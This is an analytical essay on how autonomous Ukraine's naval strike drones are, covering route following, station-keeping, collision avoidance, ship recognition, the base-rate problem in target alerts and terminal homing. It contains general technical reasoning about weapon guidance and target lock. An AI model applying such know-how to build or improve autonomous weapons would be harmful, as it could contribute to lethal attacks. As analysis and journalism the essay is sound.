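Two details in Ukrainska Pravda's history of the Magura weakly suggest that the boats could follow a programmed route. A developer who helped steer one by hand around a reservoir in the early days stressed that the team had not programmed the directions beforehand, which would be an odd thing to stress if programming them had been impossible. On the crossing of more than 500 km to the *Ivan Khurs* in May 2023, the connection "dropped repeatedly", yet the boats arrived. An autopilot may have held the route during the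 gaps, or the crew may have steered whenever it had a connection.

The Magura V5 can very likely follow waypoints. The technology is cheap and old, the manufacturer claims the drone has it, a crew member describes it, and without it a pilot would have to steer by hand all night across empty sea. Much less is public about the Sea Baby. Clark thinks that groups of Maguras "likely" travel autonomously to a point near the target, but describes the Sea Baby only as likely under remote control, with Starlink and GPS.

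Magura stands for "Maritime Autonomous Guard Unmanned Robotic Apparatus", and the word "autonomous" is easiest to justify for route-following. The boat steers itself for hours, but a person chooses where it goes, watches it on the way and can take over at any time while the link holds. To follow the route, the software needs the boat's position, heading and next waypoint. It doesn't need to detect ships and, like a ferry's autopilot, it plays no part in choosing a target.

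Still, easing the pilot's workload could have military value. The drone crew that chased the *Ivan Khurs* began the night's pursuit after a crossing that would take over 12 hours at 22 knots. A crew that has only had to watch a map during those hours is presumably less tired when it attacks than one that has steered through waves by hand.

### Holding a position

Military intelligence designed the Magura to catch ships at sea. Its chief at the time, Kyrylo Budanov, told Ukrainska Pravda that it made little sense to spend effort breaking into a defended harbour when ships were easier to intercept on duty or on the move. The boats have to be in place when a ship passes, so they have to wait unless the intelligence is precise enough for them to arrive just in time.

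Waiting in one spot is surprisingly awkward for a small boat. Wind and current push it sideways as well as backwards, and they also turn it. A ship with thrusters at the bow and stern can push back in any direction while keeping its heading, so it can stay within a few metres of a point. A boat with one steerable jet at the stern can't push itself straight sideways, because any sideways force there also swings the bow around. That leaves three rough methods:

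- The boat can point into the wind or current and use just enough power to stay where it is. This works until the wind shifts or the wind and current come from different directions.
- It can circle slowly around the point.
- It can switch off or idle, drift, and motor back once it has gone too far.

The last method probably uses the least fuel. Suppose a boat drifts at one knot and its crew will accept any position within 200 metres of the chosen point. The boat would take about 13 minutes to drift from the upwind edge of that circle to the opposite edge, and 2.6 minutes to motor back at 6 knots through the water, or 5 knots after allowing for the drift. Its engine would therefore run for about a sixth of the time, which is less than seven hours out of 40. A boat circling at 5 knots for 40 hours would travel 370 km through the water. However, the drifting boat's engine would have to start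 or come out of idle about 150 times in that period without a mechanic on board.

A simple program could handle either transit or waiting with a position, a compass and a rule about when to start the engine. A person could also do either by checking the map every ten minutes and correcting the boat's position. An outside observer would find it hard to tell whether a program or a person was steering.

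### Why endurance figures don't settle it

Sources usually give the V5's endurance as 60 hours. *Swarming and shooting down aircraft* (Miroshnychenko, 2025) reports that military intelligence gave 48 hours when it presented the boats in May 2025. Both figures, like those for the V7, are much longer than the boats can travel at cruising speed. The V5's developers claimed a range of 450 nautical miles (about 833 km), and StrategyPage gives the V7 a range of 1,000 km at 43 km/h.

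| Boat | Claimed endurance | Hours to cover its range at cruising speed | Hours left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magura V5, usual figure | 60 | about 20 | about 40 |
| Magura V5, 2025 figure | 48 | about 20 | about 28 |
| Magura V7 | 48 | about 23 | about 25 |
| Magura V7 with generator | 168 | about 23 | about 145 |

The makers must expect the boats to spend a lot of time moving slowly or staying still, which is evidence that waiting is part of the design. However, a boat that has used its whole range has no fuel left to hold a position, so the last column does not show time on station. The effect of the generator suggests that the figures mostly measure how long the electronics will keep running.

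The ranges are uncertain. Army Recognition gives the V5 both a range of 400 km and an "operational range" of 800 km, and the second figure probably means 400 km out and 400 km back. *Eurosatory 2024* (Felstead, 2024) gives 960 km and a cruising speed of 45 km/h, from a brochure that Ukrainian officials handed out at a Paris arms fair. Despite this uncertainty, a 20-hour crossing still leaves more than a day of claimed endurance.

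Without correction, a boat drifting at one knot would end up about 74 km away after 40 hours. A waiting boat must therefore have some way of staying in place. This could be station-keeping software or a crew watching it in shifts, but the endurance figure doesn't show which.

Crews' accounts to reporters favour the second explanation, at least for the V5. Online.UA's *DIU says Magura V5 drone revolutionising combat ops against Russia* reports that the hunt for a warship can last for days and that the operators have to stay focused on enemy targets throughout. The commander of Group 13 calls the attack on the *Ivanovets* an ambush, which implies some waiting, but Ukrainska Pravda's account doesn't mention how long the boats waited or how they stayed in place. In the long chase of the *Ivan Khurs*, the boats were following a moving target rather than waiting in one place, and some ran out of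 fuel. Budanov also said in 2024 that the V5 was not meant for long patrols: "Constant patrolling is not for us." His agency sent the boats out when it needed them.

There is a stronger case that NOAH X's small boat can wait for long periods, but this ability is advertised and unproven. The boat that Greek fishermen found off Lefkada was circling with its engine running. The Greek findings describe a malfunction, and a boat circles when its steering sticks to one side, though circling is also one way to hold position.

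No public test or mission record appears to show a Magura or Sea Baby keeping station without a person steering. Felstead's summary of the brochure mentions patrols, surveillance and automatic target tracking, but not station-keeping. This omission is weak evidence that the boats lack the function, because it is easy to build and unexciting to advertise. Uncrewed craft in general can loiter. Clark notes that boats running on solar power or sails can stay out for months with little human intervention. However, those boats are slow and are not expected to chase warships.

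A waiting boat could become an autonomous weapon if its software also picked a passing ship and attacked it. Staying in place doesn't help the software choose a target, but it does create more opportunities to choose one.

### Avoiding other boats

An autopilot that only follows waypoints will hit a trawler in its path. To avoid the trawler automatically, the boat has to detect it, estimate its course and speed, predict how close the two will pass, change course early enough and then return to the route.

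The prediction is the easy part. Let r be the position of the other vessel relative to the boat and v its velocity relative to the boat. If both hold their course and speed, they will be closest after a time

t = −(r · v) / |v|².

Suppose a Magura is doing 22 knots and a merchant ship is 5 nautical miles ahead and 3 to the right, crossing from right to left at 14 knots. By the formula, they will be closest in a little over 13 minutes, at about 280 metres apart, which is uncomfortably close to a ship that may be 200 metres long. Under the international collision regulations, a powered vessel normally gives way to another crossing from its right, so the Magura would have to turn or slow down.

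Obstacles are harder to detect from a boat that sits low in the water. The V5's hull rises only half a metre above the surface. The horizon is about 2.5 km away from a camera at that height, a distance the boat covers in under four minutes at cruising speed. The upper parts of a large ship would be visible from much farther away, but a rowing boat or a floating log might not show up until it was very close, especially in waves or at night.

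Radar can help a drone avoid other ships. The Magura W6P, a patrol version, has a Furuno marine radar that can detect ships at up to 30 km, large tankers at up to 60 km and small boats within 7 km, according to Euromaidan Press. It warns that the low antenna may reduce these distances, which is almost certainly true, since the radar horizon is only about 24 km for an antenna 2 metres above the water and a ship 20 metres tall. That is still more than enough warning to avoid a merchant ship if somebody is watching the radar or software is acting on it. Euromaidan Press describes the radar as a reconnaissance sensor and doesn't mention any link to the steering.

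No Ukrainian boat appears to have publicly demonstrated automatic collision avoidance. It would have been useful in the hunt for the *Sergey Kotov* in March 2024, when the ship was weaving between civilian vessels to shake off its pursuers. Group 13's commander described that chase to journalists without mentioning any such system, and the five boats that hit the ship had operators.

Ukraine may have needed autonomous navigation less than others. Clark points out that its small boats usually operate under remote control and outside shipping lanes, while the US Navy's much larger uncrewed vessels have to follow the rules of the road. Four of the US vessels spent five months crossing the Pacific in 2023, stopping in Hawaii, Japan and Australia. They navigate with robust sensors, computer vision and software that works out how other vessels are moving. Clark adds that the software relies on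 predictable kinds of artificial intelligence, such as expert systems, rather than deep learning.

A pilot glancing at a screen can be enough for a one-way boat crossing a war zone at night, but a V7 that spends a week at sea will meet more traffic, and its crew will have more chances to miss something. If its makers want to leave it waiting with nobody watching, they will need collision avoidance well before software that recognises warships.

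## Finding and choosing a target

A waiting boat is useful only if someone or something notices the right ship when it comes past. Officials and reporters tend to call this "targeting", as though it were one act, but it takes four steps:

1. Detect an object. Something in the picture is neither water nor sky, and the software draws a box around it.
2. Label it. The software sorts the object into a category such as warship, tanker or fishing boat.
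3. Propose it as a target. The software highlights the objects that fit what the crew is looking for.
4. Decide to attack. Someone gives the order, or a program goes ahead without one.

Target recognition covers the first two steps. The software is nearly always a neural network, a program trained on thousands of pictures in which people have marked and named the ships. It gives each object in a new picture a score for every category, such as 0.81 for warship, 0.12 for support vessel and 0.07 for civilian ship. Engineers set the threshold a score must reach for the program to classify the object. With a threshold of 0.8, the program would call this object a warship, but with 0.9 it would leave it undecided. The score mostly reflects how much the object resembles the training pictures, so the program can give the wrong category a high score if those pictures were very different from the conditions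 at sea.

To propose a target, a boat needs a rule that it can't get from images, such as "any warship within 5 km, but nothing in Turkish waters". A commander has to supply that rule. Choosing which proposal to attack is technically the easiest step, because a programmer could write "attack the highest-scoring proposal" in a line or two of code. Good labelling therefore doesn't show that a boat chooses its own targets, but it would remove most of the technical obstacle to doing so.

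### Looking for ships from just above the water

A small fast boat is a bad place to put a camera. Suppose the camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, which gives 32 pixels per degree. The patrol ship *Sergey Kotov* was 94 metres long and about 14 metres wide. From 5 km away it would fill

side-on: 94 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0188 radians = 1.08°, or about 34 pixels;

end-on: 14 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0028 radians = 0.16°, or about 5 pixels.

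A program may be able to recognise a warship's outline when it spans 34 pixels. A ship heading straight towards the drone or directly away from it spans only five, too few to tell whether it is a frigate, a tug or a small freighter.

A zoom lens that covers 10 degrees puts six times as many pixels across the ship as the wide view does, but the boat would need 36 such views to cover the whole horizon. It makes sense to use a wide camera for detecting ships and a narrow one for labelling them, on a stabilised mount. Without that mount, a boat swinging at 20 degrees a second would blur a 1/50-second exposure by 0.4 degrees. In the wide view, that is 13 pixels, more than twice the width of the ship seen end-on.

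Waves also make ships harder to identify. The camera is only half a metre above the surface, so when the drone is in a trough, the next wave blocks its view and the software gets only glimpses of a ship. Spray leaves drops and salt on the lens, and nobody is aboard to wipe it. A low sun reduces ships to silhouettes and covers the water with thousands of moving bright patches, some of which look like small objects. An infrared camera works in the dark, but it shows heat instead of paint, so flags and hull numbers largely disappear, and a warm funnel could belong to a warship or a freighter.

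The training pictures may not help much with this, because people mostly photograph ships in daylight, from quays and other decks. Video that the boats have recorded is far more useful, which is why Group 13's archive of past missions matters.

Range limits what a boat could find even with excellent software. If it could recognise every ship within 5 km on either side, a boat doing 22 knots would search

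10 km × 40.7 km/h = 407 km² an hour.

The Black Sea covers about 436,000 km², so searching all of it once would take one boat around 45 days, but the boat has only enough fuel for about one day. "Independent search" can therefore only mean searching a small area to which a person has sent the boat.

### What the services claim

Blackburn reported for Euronews, in *Ukraine unveils upgraded 'Sea Baby' drone*, that Brigadier General Lukashevych of the SBU said in October 2025 that the new Sea Baby had "AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting systems". The phrase is odd for a drone boat. Armed forces have long used "identification friend or foe" for a radio system in which one aircraft or ship sends a coded question and a friendly one answers automatically. A ship that doesn't answer remains unidentified. "AI-assisted" suggests that the Sea Baby's software examines images instead, which show a ship's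 type but not whose side it is on.

A ship's type is an imperfect guide to its allegiance in the Black Sea. Ukraine has almost no warships of its own, so a warship's type might suggest that it is Russian, but Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria also have navies there. A bigger problem is that most ships are neither friendly nor hostile. A program that sorted every ship into those two groups would have no correct category for a Turkish freighter, and misclassifying a neutral ship like that would be the worst mistake.

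The general may have meant software that helps the Sea Baby's gun follow what its operator is shooting at, not software that chooses ships. The SBU has also advertised automatic recognition for the gun mount, and crews in a van operated the boats he was presenting.

Military Times' *Ukraine is launching strike-drones from everything* (2026) calls the Sea Baby "primarily remote-piloted" but adds that AI-assisted targeting and navigation let the boat operate autonomously when Russia jams its communications. The article gives no source for this and doesn't specify which functions are autonomous, so the claim would be true even if an autopilot only held the boat's course without a link.

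An older version of the claim appears in *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It says Ukraine's surface boats are intended to find enemy vessels automatically and detonate on a manual command. The article mentions this only in passing, while reporting speculation about an underwater drone.

The fullest description of working software concerns the Katran. Tucker (2025), in *Deadly AI sea drones take fight to Putin’s navy*, a report for The Times of London, visited the headquarters of the Black Sea Legion, which runs the boat. Coloured boxes flash up on the operator's screen:

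- red for military vessels;
- yellow for support craft;
- green for civilian craft;
- white when the software is undecided.

The software also recommends a method of attack and estimates whether the boat's aerial drones are likely to reach their targets. The operator, who wears virtual-reality goggles with an all-round view, then selects, arms and launches a weapon.

This is much better evidence than a phrase at an unveiling, because a press officer would be unlikely to invent such details. Engineers trained the software partly on propaganda footage of naval craft from state television in Dagestan, the Russian republic on the Caspian Sea. This was resourceful, but it also suggests that good pictures of Russian vessels were scarce. Television crews film ships to look impressive, usually in daylight and with a clear view.

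A white box means the software is undecided, so a person has to decide. Without an operator, a programmer would have to choose in advance whether the boat attacks vessels marked white. Sparing them all would let warships escape, while attacking them all would hit civilians too. Tucker doesn't report how often the software assigns the wrong colour.

Some claims about the Katran's autonomy describe the interceptor drones it carries, not the boat itself. United24 Media reports that the MAC Dead Fly interceptors aboard a newer version can detect targets independently, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine shows sea drone carrying 27 AI-guided interceptors* reports that one boat carries 27 of them. The interceptors are small aircraft for shooting down Russia's Shahed attack drones, and their software doesn't help the boat choose a ship to attack.

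### "Part operator, part AI"

"Right now, target search is a combined process — part operator, part AI," the commander of Group 13 told the Associated Press in December 2025, in an interview published by The Independent. He said that in the future a crew would launch a drone and it would search for a target by itself, tell civilian vessels from military ones and "make more of the decisions".

He was speaking for a programme that Ukraine wants to sell abroad, so he had a reason to say that the boats already did all this. His account is more believable because he described it as a future feature instead. But his wording is vague. "Part AI" could mean anything from software that marks distant objects to software that ranks targets. His prediction about "more of the decisions" may or may not include the decision to attack.

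It also seems to conflict with what Tucker had described only a month earlier on the Katran, a boat that belongs to the same intelligence agency, where the software put green boxes over civilian craft and red ones over military vessels. Group 13 and the Black Sea Legion may have different software. It seems at least as likely that the two men were talking about different standards, and that the Katran's software already labels ships while the commander was waiting for labels reliable enough to act on without an operator's check. Software can label ships for an operator who checks the labels long before anyone would trust it to tell a ferry from a landing ship on its own.

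The SBU runs its boats separately, so Lukashevych could be right despite what the commander said. Still, it would be surprising if the SBU had solved by October a problem that the commander's service, with years of combat video, still described in December as future work.

Later news does not clearly show that this has changed. On 30 September 2026 the New York Times published a long report on the boats (Varenikova and Kulish 2026, translated into Lithuanian as *Naujas Rusijos siaubas*). According to a summary by the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN, *Украинские дроны стали «авианосцами» и изменили войну на море*, Ukraine sank about a third of the Black Sea Fleet with remotely controlled explosive boats. In the raid on the oil and gas platforms, a commander gave the order to launch and operators guided the aerial drones to their targets. In another summary, Charter97's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian commanders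 stress that teams that adapt quickly are what counts, not devices. Neither summary mentions a boat that picks its own target, and although summaries omit details, they would be unlikely to omit that one.

The attack on two Russian ships off Libya in November 2026 hasn't produced such a claim either. Shephard Media's *November drone digest* (2026) reports that two of the seven boats struck the corvette *Merkuriy* in Benghazi. Public accounts of the attack cover the boats, their route and their victims, but include little about the software.

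### How people have picked the targets

Group 13 starts choosing a target on land. Its commander told Ukrainska Pravda that specialists analyse each target in detail before a mission and equip the boat for that task. The Black Sea Legion also chose its targets before its raid of 21 September 2025. Tucker reports that the detachment attacked gas platforms because Russia had put radar and jamming equipment on them, and that removing the radar would open a corridor for the Maguras behind. A boat's camera could not have shown why the platforms mattered. The Maguras were to wait at sea until someone gave the order to strike. Khomenko's article for United24 Media also describes the raid but credits The Times, so the two articles are not independent accounts.

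People can also change the target during the mission, as Group 13 did on the night in February 2024 when it sank the *Tsezar Kunikov*. The unit's commander recalled that the operators redirected the boats from their original target because new intelligence showed a Russian ship moving straight towards them.

In this story, one or more people found the ship using information from outside the boats. The commander didn't reveal whether it came from a satellite, an agent or an intercepted message. People then compared two possible targets, dropped one, steered the boats towards the other and gave the order.

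The case is limited evidence. It comes from one officer, who has told the story more than once, and the events took place almost two years before he spoke of "part AI". It also doesn't show that software could not have switched targets. A boat instructed to attack any large Russian warship might have attacked the *Tsezar Kunikov* without an operator's order, provided it recognised a landing ship at night, though one instructed to attack only the original target would not have.

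Russia also sometimes sends barges and old ships out to sea as obstacles, according to Ukrainska Pravda. Operators need to ignore these, but recognition software could label an old ship correctly and still propose a worthless target. The *Sergey Kotov* tried to hide among civilian vessels.

### The OECD's "AI incident"

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of harm from AI. Its entry on the Sea Baby, *Ukraine Deploys AI-Enabled Sea Drones in Black Sea Attacks*, classes the October 2025 unveiling as an AI incident, which means that an AI system has already caused harm. A reader could easily mistake this for independent confirmation that the boats choose their own targets.

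The page carries a notice that its reasoning is AI-generated and should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members. The reasoning is roughly that an AI system has directly led to harm, because the boat uses AI to identify friend or foe and Ukraine has used such boats to damage ships and the Crimean bridge.

The argument relies on the function the general claimed as if it were established, and it attributes the old boats' record to the new boat's software. SBU personnel say operators steered the boats in the July 2023 attack on the bridge. That attack took place more than two years before the service unveiled the friend-or-foe system, and operators would hardly need software to recognise a bridge 19 km long. Even if every boat had been running a recognition program, the program would be responsible for the harm only if it had affected what the boats hit.

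The OECD does define incidents broadly, including those that cause harm indirectly. If a new Sea Baby has since sunk a ship that its software first flagged to the crew, that attack would probably qualify, but nobody has publicly documented such an attack. The unveiling would fit much better in the OECD's separate category of hazards, which covers events that could plausibly lead to harm.

A recovered drone could provide firmer evidence. *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a New York Times report in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, claims in its headline that a Russian aerial drone "completely guided by AI" killed three Ukrainian civilians. Its photograph shows a Ukrainian investigator with a Molniya drone recovered in Zaporizhzhia. The claim could still be wrong, but investigators can check a recovered drone for the chip and the program, whereas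 the OECD entry rests on coverage of a press event.

### Seven alerts, five of them wrong

Suppose that a developer does produce very good software. How good would it have to be before a commander could let it choose ships?

Take some invented numbers. A boat waits beside a busy route, and 100 ships pass, of which 2 are warships. The software recognises 95% of warships and mistakes 5% of other ships for warships. On average it will raise

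2 × 0.95 = 1.9 correct alerts and

98 × 0.05 = 4.9 false ones.

That makes about seven alerts, about five of them false. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this software as 95% accurate, but a boat that attacked every ship it flagged would hit civilian ships more often than warships.

The reason is that civilian ships are so much more common. If p is the share of warships in the traffic, s the share of warships that the software recognises and f the share of other ships that it mislabels, the chance that an alert is correct is

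p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

The same software does very differently in different waters:

| Warships among 100 ships | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 28% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 95% |

A test on pictures in which half the ships are warships would therefore make the software look far safer than it is. The Black Sea is probably closer to the top row than the bottom one, at least away from naval bases. Group 13's commander said in December 2025 that Russian warships "barely operate" and often venture only about 40 km from port, fire their missiles and go back.

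To make 95% of alerts correct when only 2 ships in 100 are warships, the developers would have to cut the share of civilian ships that the software mislabels as warships from 5% to about 0.1%. They could also have the software check each ship twice and raise an alert only if it identifies a warship both times. If errors in the two checks were independent, 100 ships would produce about 1.8 correct alerts and 0.25 false ones, so 88% of alerts would be correct. But the errors wouldn't be independent, because a freighter that looks like a landing ship in one frame will look like one in the next, and probably from another angle too. Alternatively, a commander could send the boats only to places where nearly every ship is military. That works quite well, but it works because a person has done most of the choosing. It would work less well at Novorossiysk, which is a major commercial port as well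 as a naval base.

The same software is a great help when an operator is watching. The operator checks seven ships instead of 100, and the five wrong alerts take only a few minutes to rule out. This probably best explains why "part operator, part AI" is attractive in its own right and not just as a transitional stage. But the arrangement depends on the operator actually checking the alerts. Someone who has been at the screen for a day and a half may start to trust the red boxes, particularly if the last few were right. The software would then in effect be choosing the targets, even though the crew still approved each attack.

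### Tankers and merchant ships

Since late 2025, Ukraine's sea drones have often attacked civilian ships on purpose, so a strike on one is not always a mistake. In November 2025 Ukrainian officials said that sea drones had struck tankers of Russia's "shadow fleet", the ships that carry its oil despite sanctions. Group 13's commander declined to discuss those attacks with the Associated Press.

On 6 October 2026 the tanker *Aframax Rio* caught fire off Sochi after uncrewed boats struck it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus-linked tanker ablaze off Sochi after Black Sea drone attack* (2026). The Liberian-flagged ship had links to a Cypriot shipowner. Its 23 crew members, all Indian, got off safely, according to The Maritime Executive's *Greenpeace Warns of Environmental Fallout From Tanker Attack in Black Sea*. That article attributes the attack to Ukraine and notes that both sides have attacked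 merchant ships with civilian crews. On the same day a Russian drone sank a Turkish-operated vessel off Bulgaria and killed ten people.

Even perfect recognition software would have labelled the *Aframax Rio* a civilian tanker, and a Katran operator's screen would presumably have shown it in a green box. Whoever chose it must have relied on information that a camera can't capture, such as a ship's cargo, owner, past voyages or presence on a sanctions list. Two sister ships may look identical even if only one is on the list.

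The attack off Libya also targeted a merchant ship, the *Angara*. According to Il Giornale's *Droni esplosivi contro le navi russe in Libia*, the SBU justified the choice by saying that the ship carried cargo, including military equipment, on Russia's supply routes to Syria and Libya. A mother ship had brought the boats to the area, so somebody had planned the attack around particular ships well beforehand. Under the law of naval warfare, a merchant ship can become a lawful target through what it does, such as carrying military supplies, so its appearance alone doesn't determine whether it can be attacked.

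Even experts with time and satellite pictures can struggle to tell what a ship is doing. In July 2026 Ukraine claimed to have damaged or destroyed 116 Russian vessels in the Sea of Azov in nine days. By late July the count of vessels and other targets at sea had passed 180, according to Karazy and Peleschuk (2026), in *From steppe to sea, a Ukrainian drone unit hunts Russian ships*. Vasilyeva, Santora and Vinograd, in *Ukraine pounds Russian ships in its campaign to cut off Crimea*, could verify strikes on at least 11 of the 116 and reported that it was unclear what the vessels were carrying. Elisabeth Braw of the Atlantic Council inferred that they were probably supplying Crimea, because mostly small ships use that shallow sea and oil for export usually travels in bigger ones. The Azov campaign used aerial drones with human pilots, but a naval drone's software would have faced the same problem.

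Software could partly solve the problem of identifying a particular merchant ship. Larger merchant ships have to broadcast their name and identification number by radio. The number is also painted on the ship and stays the same when an owner changes the name. A boat could carry a cheap receiver and check the broadcasts against a list of wanted numbers. But ships trying to avoid attention often switch off the transmitter or falsify the signal, and the boat would need to be very close, with a clear view, to read the painted number. If it did find a match, it would have located the ship by itself, but a person would have chosen the target beforehand.

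## Terminal homing: who steers the last few hundred metres

Once a crew has chosen a ship, someone or something has to steer the boat into it. In the attacks that crews have described to reporters, a pilot usually did this by joystick while the hull grew on the screen. With terminal homing, the boat does it alone:

1. A person marks the ship in the camera picture, for example by placing a frame over it and pressing a button. A recognition program could also do the marking.
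2. Software stores what that patch of the picture looks like.
3. When the next picture arrives, the software finds the patch that most resembles the stored one and moves the frame there. It also refreshes the stored patch, because the ship looks slightly larger each time.
4. The autopilot turns the boat towards the frame. The matching and steering repeat many times a second until the boat hits something.

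The software follows whatever patch of the image someone has framed, whether it shows a ship or a lighthouse, and doesn't need to identify it. Terminal homing is therefore much easier to build than software that distinguishes warships from freighters, and a boat can have either one without the other.

Homing runs entirely on board, so it also avoids the satellite delay. By one account, a communication delay made a Sea Baby miss the bridge support it was targeting in July 2023, so homing could be useful even on a boat that never loses its link.

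### Holding a course, following a ship, picking a ship

Reports often use a single phrase, such as "terminal guidance", for three quite different abilities.

| What the boat does when the pilot stops steering | What it needs | Can it hit a ship that turns? | Who picked the ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its last course | A compass or gyroscope | Only by luck | A person |
| Follows an object that someone has marked | A camera and target lock | Yes, while the lock holds | A person |
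| Picks an object unaided, then follows it | Target recognition as well, and a rule for choosing | Yes, but it may be the wrong ship | Software |

A boat that only holds its course isn't homing. Torpedoes could already hold a course around 1900, with a gyroscope and no electronics. A boat with target lock is homing, but it would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon only if it also picked the ship unaided and attacked without anyone's approval.

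The line between following a target and picking one is less clear in practice, because the software sometimes loses the ship it is following. Its designers can have it give up, hold the last course or search the picture for something similar. If it searches and finds a different ship, the software has in effect chosen a target, although a person marked one at the start. A manufacturer could still honestly say that the boat's operator always selects the target.

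### Twenty-three seconds

Suppose the link fails when a Magura V5 is 500 metres from a ship and doing 42 knots, or 21.6 metres per second. It will arrive in

500 m ÷ 21.6 m/s = 23 seconds.

A ship doing 15 knots covers 7.7 metres per second, so in that time it moves

7.7 m/s × 23 s ≈ 180 m.

If the ship is crossing the boat's path at a right angle and the boat keeps heading for where the ship's middle was, the boat will miss even the 113-metre *Tsezar Kunikov*, passing roughly 120 metres behind the stern.

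A good pilot would have aimed ahead of the ship, so the held course will meet it if the ship doesn't turn or change speed. But a crew that has spotted the boats is likely to do both. Waves can also knock a boat off its heading, and an error of 5 degrees puts it 44 metres to one side after 500 metres.

Close to the ship, none of this matters much. A boat aimed at the middle of a crossing ship still hits if the ship moves less than half its own length before the boat arrives. With a ship of length L, at the same two speeds, a held course is good enough from

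L/2 × 42/15 = 1.4 × L.

| Target | Length | Held course still hits from | Time left at 42 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serna-class landing craft | 26 m | 36 m | 1.7 s |
| *Ivanovets* | 56 m | 78 m | 3.6 s |
| *Sergey Kotov* | 94 m | 132 m | 6.1 s |
| *Tsezar Kunikov* | 113 m | 158 m | 7.3 s |

So homing is most valuable when the link fails more than a ship's length or two away from the target. The crew chasing the *Ivan Khurs*, a ship about 95 metres long, lost video and control at around a hundred metres. At that distance a boat doing 42 knots needs less than five seconds, in which a 15-knot ship moves about 36 metres, so a boat that simply kept going straight would have had a fair chance of hitting. (Whether a boat keeps going depends on its fallback behaviour, which comes up again in the discussion of jamming.)

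### What breaks a lock at sea

Waves are the most obvious problem. If a wave hides the ship from the low-mounted camera for a second, the boat travels 22 metres and may swing several degrees, so the ship reappears in a different part of the picture.

The ship's appearance also changes as it turns. A ship like the *Sergey Kotov* looks nearly seven times narrower from the stern than from the side. Software that refreshes its stored patch can handle a gradual change, but it can hardly distinguish a fast one from a different object. Refreshing is also risky, because if spray briefly covers half the lens, the software may store an image of the spray.

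Combat adds smoke, fire, searchlights and tracer, all of which may be brighter than the hull. The lock can also shift to another vessel that passes in front of the target. A bridge doesn't move, but its supports look alike, so the lock could slip from one to the next.

In the last seconds the ship becomes too big to fit in the camera's view. With the 60-degree camera from the earlier example, a 94-metre ship seen side-on fills the width of the picture at 81 metres. Closer than that, the software can follow only part of the ship, such as a porthole or a stretch of grey paint, but holding course is good enough by then.

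A civilian product gives some idea of the range of computer vision on small fast boats. A system from the Russian company Flymar recognises objects on the water and recommends how to avoid them, and the company claims it works at up to 300 metres, according to Vedomosti's *Для скоростных судов создали систему компьютерного зрения* (2026). A boat doing 42 knots covers that distance in 14 seconds. The claimed range may be for buoys and dinghies, which are much harder to see than a frigate. A system should also be able to follow an object that a person has already marked from farther away than it can recognise a new one.

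### What Ukraine's aerial drones have shown

Ukraine's best-documented use of terminal homing is on FPV drones, small aerial drones that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into a target. Jamming is often worst close to the target, so a drone that can finish the attack by itself is valuable.

Even there, early claims were hard to verify. The Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko posted a video of a drone hitting a tank and wrote that it had done the final stage "on its own". A later video showed a strike on a parked car. He was also asking for donations to buy more than 1,300 such drones. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* described the claims as a bit overblown. It suggested that the drones might only have held their course after the link to the operator degraded or broke, which can be enough to hit a stationary target. They might instead have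 followed an object the operator had locked onto, but the videos didn't show whether they had.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a more convincing video, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian FPV drone and which includes the text on the pilot's screen. The drone loses its signal several times early on. After 56 seconds, a menu appears with a message that the system is waiting for someone to confirm the target. Six seconds later, the drone locks on, the word "Aim" changes to "Attacking", and the drone flies to the marked point without further input.

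Because the video apparently reached the public through the Russians, the maker had less opportunity to choose a flattering example. The on-screen text also lets viewers tell a lock from a held course, which they couldn't do from the flight path alone. It shows a person confirming the target first. According to the article, a pilot has to fly the drone to a suitable starting point by hand, and the system can't aim at a particular weak spot. The inability to aim at a weak spot would matter on a boat, since Magura crews usually want the first strike to hit the engines.

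The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) that drones with functions such as target lock and terminal guidance still needed an operator, for example to identify the target. It also described failures, including a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle in January 2024 but veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw" in May 2025. He said it had trouble with moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away, although the technology normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances.

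The same study describes a possible exception. A Russian drone that flew in test groups of two to six reportedly detected and selected targets by itself, with no operator authorising the strike. The institute's judgement, now more than a year old, therefore describes most drones of that time rather than a technical limit. By 2026 Ukrainian companies were selling interceptor drones with terminal guidance installed. One such system can lock onto an aircraft from up to 2 km away, though an aircraft against the sky is among the easiest targets to track.

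Locking onto a target would be easier in some ways for a boat than for an FPV drone. In the 60-degree camera picture, a 7-metre tank 500 metres away is about 26 pixels long, while the *Sergey Kotov* would be about 340 at the same distance. A boat doesn't have to control its height, and it can carry a far larger computer than a drone that weighs a few kilograms. Its disadvantages are the low camera, the waves and the spray. A country that can build a working target lock for a small aerial drone could probably build one for a boat.

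### Has anyone put it on a boat?

There is very little public evidence that Ukraine's naval drones steer themselves over the last few hundred metres. Kasapoğlu wrote in July 2026 that Ukraine had increasingly experimented with automation, especially in the last phase of an attack, where jamming can cut communications. He was probably referring to boats, since the remark comes in a passage about naval drones. But he names no boat, company or test, and the experiments may have failed.

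Oleg Rogynskyy, who runs the company that makes the Magura, said in Shield Capital's podcast episode *UFORCE* that several "pockets" of autonomy were developing rapidly in Ukraine. One was terminal guidance in places where the enemy completely blocks communications. Shield Capital is an investor in his company, which also makes aerial drones and ground vehicles. He was speaking about Ukraine in general, and when he mentioned sea drones in the same answer, he was talking about autonomous resupply.

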